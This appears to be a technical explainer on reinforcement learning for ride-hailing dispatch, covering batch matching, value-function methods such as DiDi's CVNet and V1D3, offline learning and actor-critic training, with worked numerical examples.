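# Reinforcement Learning for Ride-Hailing Dispatch and the Safety of Learned Policies

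## What does a ride-hailing dispatcher decide?

Ride-hailing means booking a car with a driver through a phone app. Companies such as Uber, Lyft and China's DiDi each run a dispatcher, the software that assigns ride requests to drivers. DiDi matches tens of millions of requests a day, according to Qin, Tang and colleagues in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*. Lyft matches hundreds of millions a year. In its early days, Uber gave each request to the closest free driver. Dispatchers have since become more elaborate, and DiDi and Lyft have both added reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions from feedback and aims for the highest total reward over time instead of the best immediate result.

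A ride-hailing car spends much of its day without a passenger. Young, Allen and Wang (2026) estimate in *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* that ride-hailing cars covered more than 3 million kilometres a day in Toronto in 2025, about a third of it with no passenger on board. Drivers spent about 48% of their time in the app without a passenger, a share that had risen since 2022. According to *Toronto Ridehail Charts*, which draws on the city's open data, the share of time with a passenger fell from 60% in 2022 to 50% in 2025, then rose to about 56% in 2026. A dispatcher can affect some of this empty time, because its choice of driver determines how far a car travels empty to each pickup and its choice of trip determines where the car ends up afterwards. It can't eliminate all of it, because some is due to there being more drivers than riders need at that hour.

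### From request to drop-off

An order is one ride request, with an origin, a destination, a time and a fare. The rider enters the origin and destination, the app returns a quote, and the rider accepts it or gives up. An accepted order enters the dispatching system, where it waits if no suitable driver is free. The rider may cancel during the wait. Once the dispatcher picks a driver, that driver can accept or decline. A driver who accepts then drives to the pickup point, and either side can still cancel during the drive. At DiDi, a cancellation at this stage usually results from a long pickup. After the drop-off, the rider pays, the driver receives a fixed percentage of the price, and the car becomes available again at the destination.

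An assignment is therefore more like an offer than an order. How often drivers refuse seems to depend on the place. Qin, Tang and their co-authors write that DiDi's drivers seldom decline because the company gives them incentives to accept. At airports, by contrast, UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue* describes drivers passing less lucrative trips down the queue. A driver takes about 10 seconds to decline, so if the first twelve drivers decline a trip, the rider waits about two minutes before anyone sets off.

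DiDi's more recent work outside China treats refusal as a central problem. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026), a paper on DiDi's Brazilian market, separates four ways an order can fail: the rider cancels before a driver accepts, the driver does not respond, the rider cancels after acceptance, or the driver does. These failures do different damage. A rider who cancels before acceptance has probably waited too long, while one who cancels afterwards has also wasted the driver's journey.

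### Why the nearest driver can be the wrong one

Sending the closest car is not always the best choice, even though riders like short waits and a driver who reaches the pickup sooner is free again sooner. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), an account of Lyft's dispatcher written mostly by Lyft staff, shows how the rule can fail with just two riders and two drivers.

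Rider 1 requests a car at 6:00 pm. Driver A is 3 minutes away and Driver B is 2 minutes away, so the nearest-driver rule sends B. At 6:01 Rider 2 requests a car, 5 minutes from B and 10 minutes from A. B is taken, so A goes, and the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 would have taken 3 + 5 = 8 minutes, though Rider 1's pickup would have taken one minute longer.

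Uber's public page *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates the same point with an example in which two pickups take 2 and 9 minutes under the old first-come rule and 4 minutes each under the new one. Both companies address this with batch matching, in which the dispatcher collects open orders and free drivers for a few seconds and then assigns them all at once.

A batch of a few seconds would miss the better match in Lyft's example, though, because the second request arrives a minute after the first. To make that match, the dispatcher would have to keep Rider 1 waiting or predict that someone near B was about to order. Longer batches would help, but the companies keep them short so that riders get an answer sooner.

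The dispatcher also decides when to match. It can assign an order now, delay it in the hope of a better driver, or reject it. The DiDi team in Brazil built a separate module to delay unpromising driver-order pairs. The module tends to hold pairs with long pickups, but it also weighs many other signals. When the team replaced its calculated waiting times with a flat 10-second hold on the worst-rated pairs, the trip completion rate was 1.68% below that of the company's previous rules. With a flat 30-second hold, it was 2.74% below.

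### Batch matching as an optimisation problem

Within one batch the task has an exact mathematical form. Number the orders $i$ and the drivers $j$. Let $a_{ij}$ equal 1 if order $i$ goes to driver $j$, and 0 if it does not. Each possible pair carries a match weight $w_{ij}$, a score for how good that pairing would be. The dispatcher then solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every driver } j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every order } i.$$

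The first constraint gives each driver at most one order, and the second gives each order at most one driver.

In the earlier example of Lyft's two riders, suppose both orders fall into the same batch and each match has a weight of 20 minus the pickup time in minutes. The nearest-driver assignment scores 18 + 10 = 28 and the alternative scores 17 + 15 = 32, so the dispatcher chooses the alternative. The 20 is arbitrary, but the weight needs a positive constant like it. If the weight were just the negative of the pickup time, every match would lower the total, and the best solution would be to match nobody.

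A person can check every way to assign two orders to two drivers, but ten orders and ten drivers allow 3,628,800 complete pairings. The standard tool is the Hungarian method (also called Kuhn–Munkres), which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It finds the assignment with the highest total without listing them all, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of orders and drivers. Companies shrink the problem by filtering out unsuitable pairs, such as an order and a driver across town, before the solver starts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that DiDi builds the list of pairs and solves the matching every two seconds.

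An exact solver seems to be worth using. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded DiDi orders from three cities under several solvers. A greedy solver, which makes its choices one at a time without optimising the whole batch, completed between 1.3% and 2.4% fewer orders than Kuhn–Munkres, an exact solver, although its average pickup was a little shorter. These are the company's own simulations, but the pattern fits the two-driver example, where the quickest individual pickup belongs to the worse assignment.

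Choosing the weights is the harder problem. DiDi's basic production method used the negative of the pickup distance rather than the fare, which might seem the natural choice for a company that wants to maximise income. Qin, Tang and their co-authors explain that if the weights were fares, then whenever orders outnumbered drivers, the solver would in effect rank orders by price and serve the most expensive first, even if that meant long drives to the pickup. Riders with short, cheap trips would be passed over in one batch after another.

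Newer weights combine several predictions. GenMatch describes a pipeline in which models estimate, for every pair, the probability that the driver will accept and the probability that either side will cancel afterwards. A formula that engineers tune by hand turns these estimates into one weight, which the solver uses to choose matches. Engineers can therefore change the dispatcher's objective by changing the weights, without changing the constraints or the solver.

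### The wild goose chase

The nearest-driver rule does the most damage when drivers are scarce. The few free cars are then far from most riders, so pickups take longer. Long pickups keep drivers busy without a passenger and leave even fewer cars free, a spiral economists call a "wild goose chase."

Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, put it into a short equation. At any moment a working driver is idle, on the way to a pickup, or carrying a passenger. Let $L$ be the number of working drivers, $I$ the number of idle ones, $t$ the average length of a trip and $T$ the average length of a pickup. The number of trips that the drivers can complete per unit of time is

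$$\text{trips} = \frac{L - I}{t + T}.$$

The numerator is the number of busy drivers, and the denominator is the time each trip occupies a driver. Having fewer idle drivers increases both, because more drivers are busy but pickups take longer. As the number of idle drivers decreases, the fraction rises at first, then falls once the longer pickups outweigh the extra busy drivers.

Suppose, for example, that 100 drivers are working, an average trip takes 15 minutes, and the pickup time halves whenever the number of idle drivers quadruples. This last relation holds if drivers are spread evenly over a flat city and drive in straight lines.

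| Idle drivers | Average pickup (minutes) | Busy drivers | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 64 | 192 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 84 | 224 |
| 4 | 15 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 | 99 | 132 |

The first and third rows show the same number of trips, but riders wait three times as long in the third. In the last row, nearly every driver is busy, yet the city gets the fewest rides. A manager who watched only the share of busy drivers would think the service was doing well. In practice, service gets even worse, because drivers who complete fewer trips earn less and some go home.

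Castillo and his co-authors found this pattern in Uber trips in Manhattan between December 2016 and February 2017. For a given number of drivers, trips first rose and then fell as pickups lengthened. Once the market's slack dropped below a threshold the theory predicts, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved riders all rose steeply.

Their preferred solution is surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high so that fewer people order. They also consider turning some riders away, which makes the service unreliable, and limiting how far a driver can be sent, which leaves riders queuing for an unknown time. The published version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), concludes that surge pricing performs better than changes to the matching algorithm. One of the three authors worked at Uber, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion,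 but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The result suggests that when there are far too few cars, a dispatcher alone can only make the shortage less wasteful, however cleverly it assigns them.

### Every match moves a car

Batch matching as described so far considers only the current batch, but each trip also changes where a car will next be free. The Lyft team notes that if cars are scarce at the airport, serving airport-bound orders quickly may relieve the shortage. Two orders with the same fare and pickup distance can therefore differ considerably in value if one ends beside a busy station and the other in a suburb where nobody will want a car for half an hour. Over thousands of orders, the dispatcher's choices affect where cars are free later in the day.

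Companies can also influence that map through pricing and repositioning, which *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*, a survey by Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022), treats as separate modules of the platform. Pricing comes first in the sequence, and the fare affects both how many people order and how much drivers earn. Repositioning guides idle cars towards places where the platform expects demand. Human drivers can usually ignore this guidance, so platforms often pay them to follow it, whereas a match moves the car as part of a job the driver has already accepted. A platform could solve matching and repositioning together by treating a repositioning move as a trip with an imaginary rider, but most platforms solve them separately.

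In pooling, strangers share a car, so a driver may serve several orders at once and the matching constraint of one order per driver no longer holds. The software also has to recalculate the route and everyone's arrival time whenever it adds a rider. The formula above covers only the simpler case of one order per car.

### Reinforcement learning in ride-hailing terms

DiDi and Lyft adopted reinforcement learning to estimate how much a car's next position is worth. The method needs a decision-maker, called an agent. Both companies model each driver as an agent, even though the central system makes the choices. If the whole dispatcher were the agent, a single action would be a complete assignment of a city's orders to its drivers, and there would be too many possible actions to handle.

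The *state* is the driver's situation, which at its simplest is a place and a time. DiDi divides the map into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes. Lyft also includes nearby supply and demand in the state. An *action* is to serve a particular order or to stay idle. The *reward* is the fare, or the driver's earnings from it, and is zero for idling. After a trip, the driver's new state is the destination at the time of arrival. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action.

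The *value function* gives the total reward that a driver can expect from a given state onwards. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$, its usual form is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^{k}\, r_{k} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $K$ is the last step (at DiDi, the end of the day) and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen while the dispatcher follows $\pi$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later money count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a driver who earns 12 dollars now, nothing in the next step and 20 dollars in the one after has a discounted total of 12 + 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 28.2 dollars. A low discount factor produces a short-sighted dispatcher, and one close to 1 gives the evening's fares nearly the same weight as the next one. Real trips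 last for different lengths of time, so the companies use a variant of this model, the semi-Markov decision process, in which a single action can span many time steps.

Treating drivers one at a time ignores how they compete for the same riders. A spot outside a stadium may be worth a lot to the first car that arrives and very little to the fiftieth, but a value function that depends only on place and time assigns all fifty the same value.

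In this design, a conventional solver still assigns drivers to riders, and the learned values are used to calculate the weight of each possible match. That weight combines the fare with the difference in learned value between the trip's destination and the driver's current location. A hexagon's value is what drivers there go on to earn under the current dispatch policy, so the old estimates begin to go out of date once the new weights change which drivers go where.

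## How is Q-learning adapted to matching?

Q-learning is one of the best-known methods of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$: the total reward an agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and makes the best choices afterwards. After each step, the program corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

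Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Once the estimates are good, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$. This works well for Atari games, where the player has the same few joystick moves in every frame. A dispatcher, by contrast, has a vast number of possible actions, and they change every few seconds.

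### Too many actions, and never the same ones

If the whole platform is the agent, Q-learning would have to estimate a value for every complete assignment of orders to drivers, in every possible arrangement of cars and riders across the city. Just twenty orders and twenty drivers allow about 2.4 billion billion complete assignments. The Hungarian method doesn't help, because it needs a score for each driver-order pair, and the value of a whole assignment may not be a sum of pair scores. Qin and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Holler and others to show how hard it is to learn a policy for the platform as a single agent.

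The available actions also keep changing. In a game, "move left" means much the same thing in every frame, so a program can learn about it by repetition, but a trip between two particular street corners at 6:04 pm may never come up again. In principle, Q-learning can handle this if each update compares only the orders that were on offer at the time. In practice, storage is a problem because a table of Q-values needs an entry for every combination of where the driver is and where the order leads, so its size is at least the square of the number of place-time cells.

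In *Combinatorial Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Tong, Shi and colleagues consider a city 20 km across, with the map divided into 500-metre squares and the day into 10-minute slots. This gives 1,600 squares and 144 slots, or 230,400 cells. Squaring the number of cells gives about 53 billion entries. A driver serves 20 to 30 orders a day and passes through fewer than 100 cells, so most entries would stay empty.

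### One typical driver

DiDi's way out was to learn about a single typical driver and leave the coordination to the solver. Because the platform can already estimate an order's fare, destination and duration, it knows roughly where and when the driver will next be free. The worth of taking an order therefore follows from the value of its destination:

$$Q(s,\text{order}) \approx r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s'),$$

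where $d$ is the number of time steps the job takes. The program needs to store only $V$, with one number for each of the 230,400 cells. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Collect about a month of trips and idle movements from all drivers, and treat them as the experience of one generic driver.
2. Learn from these records what a driver in each place and time slot goes on to earn by the end of the day.
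3. In each new batch, calculate the advantage of every driver-order pair, meaning the fare plus the value of the destination, minus the value of where the driver is now.
4. Use the advantages as match weights and let the solver assign everyone.
5. After some days or weeks, collect the new records and learn the values again.

Textbooks call this process generalised policy iteration. It repeatedly estimates how good the current policy is and uses the estimates to build a better one. Strictly speaking, this is no longer Q-learning, because the values describe what drivers earn under the current dispatcher, while Q-learning estimates what they would earn under the best possible choices. This difference makes learning slower. Wang, Qin and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Transfer for Online Rides Order Dispatching* that each round of improvement has to run on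 the live platform for at least a day, and that the process usually needs dozens of rounds to settle.

### Trips of unequal length

The exponent $d$ comes from the semi-Markov model, which lets a trip span several time steps. The model discounts the destination's value by $\gamma^d$, so a longer trip reduces that value more. If every trip counted as one step, the discount would be the same for a five-minute trip and an hour-long one. Suppose each step is 10 minutes, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the destination has a value of \$60. The discounted value is then \$54 for a 10-minute trip and about \$35 for a 50-minute trip.

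The same logic applies to the fare. DiDi's model spreads it evenly over the trip and discounts each part:

$$\hat r = \frac{r}{d}\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}\right) = \frac{r\,(1-\gamma^{d})}{d\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a \$20 fare on a 40-minute trip counts as \$17.20. If the driver first needs 20 minutes to reach the rider, Qin and colleagues multiply the fare by a further $0.9^2$, reducing it to \$13.93, and discount the value of the destination by the same factor. Long pickups therefore lower a pair's weight even without a separate penalty for distance. In the formulas that follow, $r$ is the discounted fare and $d$ is the length of the whole job, including pickup.

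### The update and the advantage

The learning method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate by comparing it with the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. The program goes through the recorded trips one at a time. For each, it looks at the cell $s$ where the driver started and the cell $s'$ where the driver ended up, and applies

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

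The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. When the dispatcher later weighs up a possible match, it calculates the same expression with the predicted fare and arrival time:

$$w = r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s).$$

This is the advantage: how much better off a typical driver would be with this order than with the usual prospects at $s$.

Take an order that pays \$20 and ends where a driver can expect to earn another \$50 that day. Two free drivers are equally close to the rider. Driver A is in a place with a value of 60, and Driver B in a place with a value of 40. Leaving out discounting, the weights are

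$$w_A = 20 + 50 - 60 = 10, \qquad w_B = 20 + 50 - 40 = 30,$$

so the dispatcher sends B. Adding up both drivers' prospects confirms the choice. If B goes, B can expect 70 and A still has 60, for a total of 130. If A goes, A can expect 70 and B has 40, for a total of 110.

Without the subtraction, both pairs would score 70 and the solver could choose either. The subtraction makes no difference when every driver in the batch gets an order, because it lowers the total score of every possible assignment by the same amount. When there are more drivers than orders, it favours drivers in poor locations. Qin and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness. It does help offset bad luck in location, but the formula doesn't include what a driver has already earned that day.

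A weight can also be negative. A \$5 trip that took Driver A from a place with a value of 60 to one with a value of 30 would score −25, and a solver that followed the formula literally would leave A idle and the rider waiting rather than match them.

Now suppose that B completes the \$20 trip and that the learning rate is 0.1. The old estimate for B's starting cell was 40, and the trip suggests 70, so the new estimate is

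$$40 + 0.1 \times (20 + 50 - 40) = 43.$$

Idle time also changes the estimate. If another driver waits in that cell for a whole slot without an order, and the cell has a value of 39 in the next slot, the estimate falls to $43 + 0.1 \times (0 + 39 - 43) = 42.6$. Over a month of records, thousands of such corrections move each value towards what drivers there typically go on to earn. The program fixes end-of-day values at zero, so late-evening values depend on the last few fares, and earlier values build on later ones.

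### DiDi's table and its gaps

DiDi originally broadcast each order to all available drivers within a certain radius and gave it to the first who accepted. It later replaced this with central batch matching, and research on reinforcement learning began in 2017. The first version, which Zhe Xu and co-authors published in 2018, used the method above, with $V$ stored as a table. All learning took place offline, so during dispatch the system only had to look up values and solve the same matching problem as before. It ran about as fast as the version that minimised pickup distance, which was a large part of its appeal for a service covering hundreds of cities.

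Qin and colleagues list the table's weaknesses. It can include only a few features, because each one multiplies its size. Splitting each of the 230,400 cells by ten levels of nearby demand, for example, would produce 2.3 million cells. The table has no reliable estimate for cells that drivers rarely or never visited, and sparse data produce isolated spikes in its estimates. A table built for one city is also useless in another. Lyft had the same problem with sparse data, and Azagirre and colleagues replaced the table with a simple linear formula that the system updates as it runs.

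### A Q-network that takes the order as input

Later in 2018, Wang and colleagues returned to Q-learning, but replaced the table with a neural network. The standard design, the deep Q-network that had learned to play Atari games, takes the state and produces one output per action. A separate output for each action is impossible when the possible actions are all the trips in a city. Their network instead takes the state and the order together and outputs one estimate of $Q$ for that pair. The state consists of the driver's coordinates and the time in seconds, with optional figures on nearby supply and demand. The order consists of its destination and drop-off time.

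The update still needs the highest $Q$ value at the next state, but nobody knows which orders will be open when the driver gets there. Wang and colleagues therefore treat past trips that began in the same hexagon and time slot as the drop-off as the available orders. If there were none, they let the driver wait until some appear. They also search the neighbouring hexagons, ring by ring, allowing for driving time. They add these waits and empty drives to the training data because the original records contain few of them, and the network would otherwise learn little about how to leave areas with few orders.

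They also found it helpful to train from the start on many trips that end at midnight. Targets for earlier values depend on values later in the day, so errors in the late values spread backwards through the whole day.

The result is still a network for one driver. To use it for many drivers, the team reduces it to a table of $V$ by taking either the best or the average $Q$ over each cell's past trips, then calculates advantages as before. The best $Q$ describes a driver who always gets the most lucrative order in the area, which can't be true of every driver there at once. The average describes what drivers could expect under the old dispatcher.

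In practice, the network had trouble with thin data because it now needed examples of orders as well as places. When DiDi researchers later evaluated it at popular locations in one city, some of its values were negative, even though a driver's future fares can't be less than zero. Most of the strange values came from locations that were missing from the training data.

### CVNet: a map at several resolutions

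The next system, CVNet (short for cerebellar value network), returned to learning $V$. *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2021), presented in 2019, describes how it handles areas with few trips. CVNet lays several hexagon maps over the city, and the hexagons on each finer map have one seventh the area of those on the next coarser one. Each hexagon has its own short list of learned numbers, and the network represents a location by averaging the lists of all the hexagons that contain it. Downtown, the small hexagons have enough trips for their lists to capture local detail. In a remote suburb, a small hexagon may have no trips, but the list for the large hexagon around it still reflects what nearby drivers experienced.

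The team also trained the network to be smooth. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|V(s_1) - V(s_2)| \le L\,\lVert s_1 - s_2 \rVert \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2,$$

so that a small change in place or time can change the value only a little. CVNet's training adds a penalty on an upper bound for $L$. Without it, the bound exploded as training went on. To check the effect, the researchers added random noise to the network's first layer. The values from the network with the penalty changed far less than those from the network without it. An erratic value does double damage here, since it distorts the match weights and also serves as a target for other values in the next round of training.

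CVNet can also use live information, such as the number of orders and free drivers nearby in the last minute. This information is available for the driver's current location, but not for the destination half an hour from now. The team therefore trained a second network to reproduce the first one's average output without the live inputs, and used it for destinations. Rush hours also shift by as much as 30 minutes from day to day, so in training they paired each trip with conditions drawn from a window around its time instead of the exact minute.

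Tang and colleagues balance income against waiting by adding another term to the advantage, such as the negative pickup distance multiplied by a weight. Raising the weight shortens pickups but lowers total driver income.

DiDi tested a much simpler version, "CVNet Basic", on the live platform because of restrictions in the online system at the time. This version uses a single hexagon map and no live information, and it stores the values in a lookup table. The paper reports only simulation results for the multi-resolution map and the live inputs.

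Wang and colleagues introduced transfer between cities in their work on the Q-network because training was slow. A month of data from one mid-sized Chinese city took around 30 hours to train on a machine with a six-core processor and one graphics card. Their design splits the network into two connected tracks. One processes locations, which are specific to each city, and the other processes inputs that carry over between cities, such as the time of day and the local balance of orders and drivers. After training on a source city, they copy the second track into the new city's network, freeze it, and train only the rest. In the CVNet simulations, drivers in three cities earned more at a given pickup distance when the network reused training from another city than when it was trained from scratch.

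### Updating the values during the day

A value learned from last month's trips can't reflect demand from tonight's concert. CVNet tries to solve this with live inputs, but its network must then respond sensibly to every unusual combination of conditions. *Value Function is All You Need* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a more direct approach, V1D3, which keeps learning while it dispatches. After each round of matching, it applies the update to every available driver, using the fare and destination for drivers who received an order and a reward of zero for those who didn't.

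The online value depends only on location because it is always estimated for the current time. In Tong and colleagues' example city, this would cut the table from 230,400 entries to 1,600, few enough to fill with fresh data.

Learning only from the current day has its own faults. Data are scarce in small cities and quiet hours, and the latest events get too much weight. There is a subtler problem too. At 4 pm the online values reflect the day up to 4 pm, while a driver wants to know about the evening. V1D3 therefore blends in values that DiDi has learned offline from past days, at the times when demand usually changes character, such as the end of the morning rush:

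$$V(s) \leftarrow \omega\, V(s) + (1-\omega)\, V^{\,t}_{\text{offline}}(s).$$

Suppose the online value of a district is 80, its usual value at that hour is 40, and $\omega$ is 0.25. The blended value is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50, and the online updates continue from 50.

In one simulation, the researchers added 300 extra orders at a single point over four minutes. Values there and nearby rose, then returned to normal as drivers served the orders. When the researchers added extra drivers instead, the values fell.

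They also compared V1D3 with CVNet and with the online-only program from Tong's team that had won the dispatching track of the 2020 KDD Cup, a data-science competition. For this, they replayed DiDi's records from three cities. The most revealing results come from weekends in the city where drivers were scarcest. The figures show the change relative to a dispatcher that minimises pickup distance.

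| Method | Total driver income | Orders answered | Orders completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online only (KDD Cup winner) | +5.3% | −2.0% | −2.9% |
| Offline only (CVNet) | +2.2% | +7.0% | +4.3% |
| Blended (V1D3) | +8.0% | +1.6% | +0.5% |

The online-only program earned drivers more while completing fewer rides, so its average completed ride must have cost roughly 8% more. Tang and colleagues describe V1D3 as matching or beating CVNet on orders answered and completed, but it clearly did worse in this city at weekends. The averages cover only two days, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, a method can raise driver income without serving more riders, and a value function that counts only fares rewards extra rides only for the fares they bring in.

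### Orders that may fall through

All the updates so far assume that a driver who receives an order will complete it. Many orders end in a refusal or a cancellation instead. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, a paper on a later DiDi dispatcher, weight the two outcomes by their probabilities. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the ride goes ahead, the update is

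$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\Big[\,p\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\Big].$$

With probability $p$ the driver earns the fare and moves to the destination. Otherwise the driver earns nothing and stays put. In the earlier example, with $p$ at 0.7 and no discounting, the target is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61 instead of 70, and the new value is 42.1 instead of 43.

The team considered waiting to update with each trip's real outcome but rejected this because it would require a fast and reliable feed of every trip's result back into the dispatcher. The update with probabilities can run as soon as the solver has made its choice, but the values then depend on another model, which estimates $p$ from historical data. If that model's estimates are too optimistic for a district, the district's value will tend to be too high as well. The formula also assumes that the driver travels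 no distance when a rider cancels, although the same paper mentions drivers who relocate for nothing in such cases. As written, it also applies the same discount to every trip, however long.

The 2022 system differs from V1D3 in other ways too. It omits the offline values because the team found them hard to maintain and to blend in well at scale. It also replaces each fare in the update with a rolling average for the area where the order starts, so that a temporary promotion or price surge doesn't look like a lasting change in the area's value.

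The system calculates each match weight by rescaling the fare, the change in value and any business penalty (for a long pickup, say) to between 0 and 1, combining them with adjustable coefficients, and multiplying the result by $p$. Engineers can easily change the balance between these terms, but the match weights are no longer plain advantages, and the total that the solver maximises no longer estimates anyone's income in money. The team sets the coefficients by automated search in DiDi's simulator.

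### Learning from a fixed log

The table, the Q-network and CVNet all use offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try out new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the analyst can't change the assignments that produced the log. Offline learning appeals to ride-hailing companies because experiments on real riders are expensive. Wang and colleagues preferred historical trips to a simulator because a realistic model of a whole city is hard to build.

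Estimating what drivers earn under the old dispatcher is fairly safe, because the log records exactly that. Estimating the value of the best possible choice is riskier, because the log may hold few examples of it and taking the maximum favours orders whose value the program has overestimated. If ten orders are all worth \$50 and each estimate is off by up to \$10 in either direction, the highest estimate will be about \$58 on average. Each update passes the excess on to earlier states. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem with Double DQN, in which one copy of the network picks the best order and another estimates its value, so an order picked because one copy overestimated it is less likely to be given too high a value.

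Markets change, so even the answer to the safe question goes out of date. *Pattern Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Order Dispatching* (2021) builds on the observation that the relative values of places are often more stable than their absolute values. If a holiday halves earnings everywhere, a driver will probably still earn more near the railway station than in the outer suburbs. The method uses this pattern from old data to help estimate values in the new conditions. Unlike Wang and colleagues' approach, it doesn't require a neural network whose layers engineers can copy.

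DiDi's papers moved away from relying on logs alone. V1D3 uses the offline values to stabilize its online learning, while the 2022 system drops them, although its completion model still learns from historical data. With either approach, reinforcement learning can still settle on a poor policy without any warning sign, a general weakness that the economics survey describes. A log from the old dispatcher is little help in detecting this because it doesn't contain the trips that the new policy would have produced.

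### What independence costs

The driver-centred model assumes that the fleet's value is the sum of its drivers' values, which *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem* (2023) calls separability. This holds exactly if each driver's value depends on where all the other drivers are and which orders are open, because total income is the sum of individual incomes. DiDi's $V$ depends on far less, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is then only an approximation.

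The error grows when many cars head for the same place. Suppose ten orders in one batch all end in a suburb with a value of 50 per car, which the program learned on days when two cars at a time arrived there. The match weights for the ten trips include a total of 500 in future earnings. If the suburb's riders will bring in only 200 that evening, the dispatcher has overvalued the trips by 300. The solver's constraints prevent two drivers from getting the same order in the current batch, but they don't account for the ten drivers competing for riders once they reach the suburb.

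*Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes each driver in DiDi's method as following a separate policy to maximise their own income. This matches how the values are defined but is less accurate for the final assignment, where the solver maximises the total across drivers and will give one driver a worse order if another gains more than the first loses.

An experiment in the V1D3 paper shows how bad the problem can get, though in repositioning rather than matching. The program that had won the repositioning track of the KDD Cup treats each vehicle as a single agent and sends it wherever the estimated $Q$ is highest. It beat a policy copied from human drivers when it controlled 100 vehicles, but its average income per vehicle fell by over 15% when it controlled 2,000, more than a fifth of all the simulated vehicles. A likely cause is that it sent similar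 vehicles to the same place. It had citywide data on orders and vehicles, so a lack of information doesn't explain the drop.

V1D3's income per vehicle varied by less than 0.7% over the same range. V1D3 updates its values about 150 times between repositioning rounds, so areas that fill up with cars become less attractive. It also picks destinations at random, with better places more likely to be chosen. Matching should suffer less from crowding than repositioning does, because riders choose the destinations and don't all want to go to the same place.

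Despite its drawback, the assumption has spread well beyond DiDi because it makes the problem solvable. *Neural Approximate Dynamic Programming for On-Demand Ride-Pooling* (2019) uses a similar split for pooled rides. It estimates each vehicle's future value separately, so the number of estimates grows linearly with fleet size instead of exponentially.

Researchers still use independent Q-learning for matching. *RideGym* (2026), a standard software interface for testing ride-sharing methods, includes a method called REDA among its benchmarks. REDA's network estimates a Q-value for each vehicle-order pair as if the vehicles learned independently, and a solver then picks the assignment with the highest total. Another benchmark, BMG-Q, builds on the same kind of network and adds information about neighbouring vehicles. Its estimate for a trip can therefore change when other vehicles are nearby,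 unlike a value that depends only on place and time.

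## What do actor-critic methods add?

Value methods estimate the value of a place or a trip and leave the decision to a solver. Actor-critic methods also train the policy that makes the decision. One network, the actor, takes in the current state and outputs a probability for each possible action. A second network, the critic, estimates value, which provides a baseline for measuring whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected.

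### How the actor learns

Suppose an idle car can either wait where it is or drive to the next district, and the actor gives each option a probability of 50%. The critic expects the car to earn \$30 by the end of the hour. The car waits, gets a \$12 trip, and finishes in a place where the critic expects it to earn another \$25. Waiting has led to \$37 instead of \$30, an advantage of \$7. DiDi uses the same kind of quantity as a match weight, but here it corrects the actor:

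$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The symbol $\theta$ is the actor's adjustable numbers, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat A$ is the advantage, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the actor gave the action it took. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change in $\theta$ raises that probability fastest. A positive advantage therefore makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one less likely. If a single number controls how likely the actor is to wait, and the learning rate is 0.02, the probability of waiting rises from 50% to about 51.7%. Meanwhile, the critic corrects its estimates by temporal-difference learning.

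Subtracting the critic's expectation matters because fares are never negative. An update that used the raw \$37 would make almost any action the actor tried more likely, so the actor would learn only slowly to favor good choices over bad ones.

A large update can also ruin a policy, because the damaged actor then generates the next round of experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) guards against this. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Timing the Match* that PPO compares an action's probability under the new and old policies and limits the credit for changes beyond a set range, typically 10% or 20%. With a 20% limit, an actor that waited half the time gains nothing in that round from raising the probability of waiting above 60%.

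### What a match weight leaves out

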